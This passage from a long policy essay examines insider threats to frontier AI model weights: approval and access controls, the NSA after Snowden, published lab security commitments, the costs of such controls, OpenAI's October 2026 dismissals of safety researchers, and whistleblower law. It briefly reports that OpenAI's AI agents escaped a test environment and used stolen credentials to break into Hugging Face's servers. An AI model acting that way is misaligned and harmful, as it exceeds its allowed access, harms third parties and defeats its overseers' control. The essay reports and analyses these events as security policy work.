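| 1 in 2 | 1 in 400 |

A lab could move down this table for several reasons. Beliefs spread among people who work together, so if one engineer has decided the model belongs to everyone, a close colleague is more likely than a stranger to think so too. In Herbig's figures, friends or family brought in about two-fifths of the recruits since 1990. I suspect the most common reason would be a busy approver trusting a colleague who has a good excuse.

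A lab can make careless approvals less likely by having the system, rather than the requester, choose the approver, preferably from another team, and by requiring a written reason that the approver can check. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that more people can see a change and object. The delay also helps if an insider has taken over a colleague's computer and uses it to approve their own request overnight.

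### What happened at the NSA after Snowden

The National Security Agency tried several of these controls after Edward Snowden's leak. In June 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency was introducing a two-person rule for system administrators. That August he said it would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90%, mainly by automating their work.

In August 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the National Security Agency had made some improvements but had not fully achieved its aim of reducing the insider threat. The agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with special access to its systems, or the number who could transfer top-secret data. It had also failed to lock some of its server racks consistently. It no longer had the spreadsheet containing its original count of privileged users, so it couldn't show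 how much that number had changed.

In two later cases, contractors still managed to remove secret material, though the agency's records made one of them easy to find afterward. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, who had been taking secret material home since the 1990s and had continued after Snowden's leak. Investigators seized about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it secret, but prosecutors never showed that he had given any to anyone else. In May 2017 Reality Winner printed a secret report on Russian election hacking and mailed it to a news site. The agency's records showed that only six people had printed the report, and the FBI arrested her less than four weeks after she printed it.

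Nobody has published figures showing whether the NSA's changes reduced leaks overall. The clearest lesson for a lab is that limits on access are much easier to announce than to enforce, and that it needs to count the people who have access before it starts reducing their number.

### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic has published more detail about insiders than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, including what it does not try to stop. In October 2024 it described plans, which it called non-binding, for a stricter set of protections known as ASL-3. These included separate clearance levels for staff, research tools that give no direct access to the weights, and temporary access that requires a written justification and another employee's approval. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them.

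On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 standard had to protect against. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the standard, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It announced then that it had two-party authorization for access to weights and early egress limits.

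Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who had continuing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Under the standard, Anthropic still promised strong controls against all other insiders, but a slow insider would fall outside the standard's scope once they earned the right to request access.

Critics objected to the timing and to how many people the exclusion might cover. One had read it as applying to perhaps 50 to 100 Anthropic employees. An Anthropic employee replied that "insider" could also include people at the cloud companies that run its models, which the critic thought might raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000. The employee argued that models at that level were dangerous mainly in the hands of individuals or small terrorist groups, and that the company already had its own reasons to keep the trusted group small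 and well vetted. The employee also offered to push for clearer wording.

This is a reasonable argument for the priorities, since a lone terrorist is unlikely to have a friend with access to the weights. The argument is weaker for an insider who leaks the weights publicly, because any terrorist could then obtain them.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, promises to maintain or improve the company's ASL-3 protections. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends much stronger protections, with security roughly at SL4 and controls under which even malicious insiders with the greatest access, up to and including the chief executive, could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone.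 The company thinks AI could be capable of automating that work as early as 2027.

Anthropic's plans for itself are mostly monitoring and research. By January 2027 it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behavior by insiders. In October 2026 it reported that it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and was running real work there to measure the loss of productivity. The prototype did not focus on equally strong physical security. In May Anthropic had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

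Anthropic removes details from the public version of its security plan, partly to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to every full-time employee. This lets staff hold the company to its promises, though it would also help a patient insider learn where the defenses are weak.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they do

OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to the storage holding its research models' weights required approval from more than one person, and that its research systems could connect only to internet addresses on an approved list. The list would stop an employee from uploading a model directly to a personal account, but it doesn't cap how much data can leave, since someone might misuse an approved address.

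In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also restricted which employees could discuss some projects. During development of its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared office areas. The company also kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection and used fingerprint checks for certain rooms. One person described the early arrangement as all or nothing, though OpenAI later gave people access to the projects they needed. These rules would protect training methods more than weights. They also seem hard to reconcile with the 2026 reports of OpenAI's shared code repository.

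The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's security level SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, so a model could seriously help with an attack without the framework recommending protection against a trusted employee. Google may well do more than its framework recommends.

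These descriptions all come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can check very few of them. The speaker in *Security*, the FAR.AI talk from May 2025, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few were trying parts of SL4 and others were well behind.

### What the controls cost

Staffing is one of the easier costs to estimate. RAND's benchmark for SL3 calls for a security team of at least 5% of the workforce, and Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5% to 10% of its employees to do security or related work. At a company of 5,000, that is 250 to 500 people. At $400,000 each per year, they would cost $100 million to $200 million annually, though most of their work would also protect against outside hackers.

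The harm from slower research, including safety research, is harder to measure and may be larger. A lab that adopts SL3 must rebuild the debugging and interpretability tools that read the full weights, or move that work into a sealed room. A quota on output can also run out quickly. Suppose each of a model's 100 layers produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. A researcher who wanted to copy them all out would need two megabytes per token and would use up a one-gigabyte monthly quota on 500 tokens, less than a page of text. The researcher could analyze the numbers on the protected server and take out only the results, but someone would first have to build the tools for that.

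Waiting also costs money. If a fault in the code that handles the weights stopped 10,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each, a 24-hour wait before fixing it would waste $480,000. At SL5, RAND would forbid engineers from plugging an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix an urgent problem with the public service.

Separating projects is probably the most expensive control for a research lab. Two teams may spend months on the same idea, or one may repeat an experiment that the other already knows has failed. Robert Oppenheimer made much the same argument for open discussion at Los Alamos. If separation made 1,000 researchers 5% less productive, the lab would lose the work of 50 people, or $25 million a year at salaries of $500,000. The speaker in *Security* thought the extreme separation typical of government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.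 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect a lab to operate differently under the strictest protection for methods, which could include limits on researchers' travel and communication.

Keeping most people away from the raw weights takes little effort by comparison. Most of that effort goes into building good interfaces, and once those exist, most researchers can work much as before.

### Who still has broad access?

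Even if a lab lets very few people copy the weights, somebody has to run the systems that enforce that limit. Administrators manage accounts, encryption keys and backups, and engineers maintain the software that requires a second approval. Snowden was an administrator, and the NSA found it hard to do without such people. A lab that counts only the 20 people allowed to copy the weights may miss others who could give themselves permission.

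RAND treats changes to the security system as seriously as access to the weights. At SL4, activity records go through a one-way connection to a separate network, so an administrator can't erase the evidence. RAND also calls for several layers of defense that would each hold if all the others failed, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. No one person should control more than one layer, because the layers would then not be independent.

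AI agents make it harder to count the people who can reach the weights. Agents now do much of the work at frontier labs, and some need broad access to do it. An employee who can't read the weights might be able to instruct an agent that can, so a lab has to limit what its agents may do for each person as well as what that person may do directly.

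## How can a lab guard against leaks without silencing its critics?

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They denied acting outside the company's norms and warned that their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

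### The two accounts

Two of the three researchers had helped investigate a serious accident. In July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to examine the incident independently.

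Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He says the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while Korbak was working on it.

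Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so people can follow their reasoning and check it for signs of trouble. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations.

Jasmine Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. By her account, the department didn't, and when she later opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. If her account is right, OpenAI left unneeded access in place, which RAND's advice on expiring permissions is meant to prevent.

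OpenAI says this account leaves out a lot. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company said in an internal memo that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

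Neither side has described the material in detail. No published account mentions model weights, and Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property. The three also deny being behind a September news story about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model. Even by the company's account, the dispute was about confidential information, which is very different from copying a model.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, Aschenbrenner later said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had removed the sensitive parts before sharing it and only wanted feedback. He had also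 sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its weights. OpenAI said it did not fire him over the memo. Whatever the reason, employees saw the company fire someone who had recently complained about how it protected its weights.

### What secrecy rules can cost

A lab has good reason to limit what its staff tell outsiders, since even a well-meant conversation with a safety researcher may reveal a training method. A safety concern can also depend on a trade secret. For example, if a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to follow, an employee can't fully explain the danger without saying something about the design.

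But the same rules can keep people from reporting dangers. A cautious employee who isn't sure whether a test result is confidential will probably say nothing, especially after seeing colleagues lose their jobs. The risk of losing money can also keep people quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but someone who needed the money might well have signed.

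The employees who worry most about AI are often the ones a lab relies on to find its mistakes. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a July petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Even if each of them had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking weights in a given year, which is far above the known rate for American spies, OpenAI would have had to treat all 394 as suspects to find about one leaker every 25 years.

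People can't put model weights into words, so a lab can set very strict limits on copying them without restricting what its staff say about safety. It needs rules on speech mainly to protect its training methods and its customers' data, and it can make those rules fairly specific. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A useful policy would list what staff can share with each approved evaluator and name someone who can settle doubtful cases within a day or so.

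Outside evaluators also become insiders if they get enough access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September to give some of them ongoing access similar to an employee's. This would give a lab more people to guard against, but evaluators can do most of their work through the same restricted tools as the lab's own researchers, and few should need to copy the weights.

When a lab suspects an employee, it can suspend their access immediately and take longer to decide about their job. That protects the weights while the employee sees the allegation in writing and answers it. The lab may need to withhold some details, such as the name of a colleague who reported them, but it can usually tell the employee what it thinks they did.

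### When suspicion falls on the wrong people

A lab can lose good people to a security program without dismissing them. David Tenenbaum, a civilian engineer at the US Army's tank command in Michigan, was an Orthodox Jew who spoke Hebrew and worked with Israeli officials for his job. In early 1997 investigators gave him a polygraph test on the pretext of upgrading his clearance. The examiner reported that he had admitted giving classified information to Israeli officers, which Tenenbaum denied. FBI agents searched his home, but prosecutors never charged him. He did not get his clearance back until 2003.

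In a July 2008 review of how the Army had treated Tenenbaum, the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that he had faced "unusual and unwelcome scrutiny because of his faith and ethnic background." In early 1997, at about the time agents were searching Tenenbaum's house, the Defense Intelligence Agency was renewing Ana Montes's clearance. She had no family ties to Cuba, so an investigator looking for such ties would have missed her.

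The China Initiative repeated the problem on a larger scale. The US Justice Department started it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended it in February 2022, after complaints that it had created a perception of bias. *MIT Technology Review* reviewed 77 of its cases in December 2021 and found that only 19 included a charge under the main law against economic espionage and trade secret theft. Many of the cases against academics were about whether they had disclosed Chinese funding or jobs. Of the 148 people charged, 130 were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the time of the review.

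One of the others was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021 for allegedly hiding Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning that the department had not required him to disclose those affiliations.

Researchers have tried to measure how this affected scientists nobody had accused. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues reported a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, carried out between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

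People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer the survey, and the pandemic had increased hostility toward Asian Americans for reasons unrelated to prosecutors. A second study, *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, uses citations instead of survey answers. It compares American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with similar Americans who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, the first group's papers were cited less. Together, the two studies make it likely that the scrutiny damaged research well beyond the people under investigation.

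A frontier lab could suffer the same damage faster. Scrutinizing employees by nationality would affect much of the staff, most of whom could find another job within weeks. Some would take what they know to a competitor. An engineer who feels suspected because of their country of birth also has less reason to report an approach from that country's intelligence service.

### Can a lab change the motive?

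Access controls hinder people who want to leak model weights. A lab can also try to reduce the number of employees who want to leak by giving staff somewhere to take a serious objection, treating them fairly, and letting them admit to a problem before it becomes a disaster.

An internal channel needs to be run by someone who has the power to act and doesn't report to the manager the complaint is about. There is some evidence that channels like this help companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports made by employees through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more faced fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid less to settle them. But well-run companies may simply have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits, and the study did not measure leaks.

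*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg, provides evidence for fair treatment that is closer to an experiment. Greenberg followed three factories owned by one company, two of which cut pay by 15% for ten weeks after losing contracts. At one, the company's president spent about 90 minutes explaining the reasons, apologizing and taking questions, while at the other a manager announced the cut in about 15 minutes. Theft rose at both, but by much more where the explanation was short, and it fell again when full pay returned. The third factory, which kept its usual pay, had no comparable rise.

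Carnegie Mellon's CERT team has applied this idea to insider risk. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore and colleagues, 2016) argues that employers rely too much on restricting and watching staff, and should also strengthen their interest in their work, their ties with colleagues and their sense that the employer supports them. In a small survey of organizations with insider threat programs, those that employees saw as more supportive reported less insider misconduct. The team rightly called its work exploratory, because a survey taken at one time can't show whether support prevents misconduct or whether having few incidents makes it easier for employers to be supportive.

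These measures are cheap and worth having anyway, because people do better work for an employer they trust. But the evidence is much more about resentful employees than ideologically motivated ones. A factory worker who feels cheated may steal less after an apology, but an engineer who thinks one company should not control superintelligence isn't complaining about how the lab has treated them.

### A way out for someone who has gone too far

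David Charney, the psychiatrist who co-wrote the critique of MICE, has proposed a way out for people who have already begun spying. He interviewed three imprisoned American spies at length, including Robert Hanssen, and concluded that many spies come to regret spying but feel trapped, because their handlers may expose them if they stop and they go to prison if they confess.

In a 2014 paper, Charney suggested a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, a small government office, separate from the intelligence agencies, where a spy could turn himself in. Someone who confessed fully would avoid prison and publicity but would still face penalties such as returning the money and paying fines. The government would learn of its losses years sooner than it otherwise might, and foreign services would have to wonder which of their agents had come forward.

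One objection is that a guaranteed exit makes people less afraid to copy the weights in the first place. Suppose that without an exit, ten people would copy a model's weights and all ten would pass them on. If the exit tempted two more people to copy the weights, there would still be fewer leaks as long as at least three of the 12 confessed before passing them on.

Nobody knows the real numbers, because no government is known to have tried the idea. Three interviews with caught spies are weak evidence about the many people who might consider confessing. Hanssen also stopped spying for long periods and then started again, which could mean he wanted a way out or was waiting for the danger to pass.

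The proposal works less well for weights than for documents, because a confession can't undo the leak once a model is online. An exit would be most useful earlier, for an employee who has told a stranger too much, or who has a copy on a drive at home and is having second thoughts. A lab can't promise that prosecutors will leave such a person alone, but it can promise not to fire anyone who promptly reports being approached, and to treat a quick confession as a strong reason for leniency.

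### Would it have moved Montes or Hall?

These measures probably would not have stopped Montes. Her agency gave her awards and interesting work, and her quarrel was with American foreign policy, which no personnel office could change. Lawful opposition to that policy was having some success when she agreed to work for Cuba in December 1984. Two months earlier, Congress had banned American military aid to the Contras, though officials in the Reagan administration secretly evaded the ban. At her sentencing in 2002 she said that she had "obeyed my conscience rather than the law," which suggests she had not been looking for a way to confess.

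Theodore Hall is a less certain case. He was very young, he acted within a year of reaching Los Alamos, and he had no approved way to object to American policy on the bomb. He might have waited if an official had taken his worry seriously. But he wanted the Soviet Union to have the bomb, and being heard would not have given him that. The scientists who used official channels achieved little. In July 1945 about 70 of them signed Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. The petition went up the project's chain of command and had not reached President Truman when the bombs fell. An amnesty would have come too late for Hall as well, because he had handed over a description of implosion before the end of 1944.

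Klaus Fuchs might have used the exit Charney proposes once he began to have doubts, but by then he had already given away the design of the plutonium bomb. Fair treatment and a working channel for complaints might have helped most with Chelsea Manning, who was obviously distressed and had an indifferent supervisor. Measures like these seem most likely to work with people who are still wavering or who have a grievance their employer can fix.

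### What the law protects

An employee who finds a real danger should not have to depend on the lab's goodwill. American law gives AI staff some protection, but it has large gaps. There is no single federal whistleblower law for private companies, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, which excludes many of the risks that worry AI researchers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier labs to punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The largest labs must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and must tell them how it is responding. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this too narrow for risks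 that are still uncertain.

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is not catastrophic. An employee punished for such a report could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not act, sue in federal court. The remedies include reinstatement and double the lost pay, according to Congress.wiki. A lab could not make staff sign these rights away.

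| | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Lab employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Illegal conduct, a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness that could let a foreign entity obtain the technology | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or the employer |
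| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, including former staff and contractors | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer or a public authority; the public only in limited cases |

The bill has not left committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the defense bill, but it was not yet law (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Other AI legislation has had trouble in the Senate, where Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

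The bill would directly help prevent leaks. An engineer who found a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly guarded server could report it to the government without fear of losing their job. Aschenbrenner's warning about foreign theft is the kind of report it would cover.

These laws would offer less protection for the conduct at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals. METR is a nonprofit, so it isn't among the recipients listed in SB 53 or the federal bill. Korbak says he was doing his assigned work with METR, not reporting wrongdoing to it. An employee in his position needs clear permission from the company more than a whistleblower law.

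None of these laws protects someone who publishes a model's weights. SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports only to particular recipients, which don't include the public. The European directive sometimes protects public disclosure, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or the danger is imminent. Even then, the person must reasonably believe that what they disclose is necessary to reveal the breach. Test results or internal messages could meet that condition, but it is hard to see how model weights would, since they are just a large set of numbers.

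American trade secret law makes a similar distinction. Since 2016 it has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover posting a file online, because that isn't a disclosure in confidence. SB 53 also requires the largest labs to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by people inside or outside the company.

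In Europe, an employee who thinks that independent experts need to examine a dangerous model can lawfully tell the European Commission's AI Office what they have seen. Under the AI Act, the office can demand access to the model and test it through the lab's own systems, without anyone copying it.
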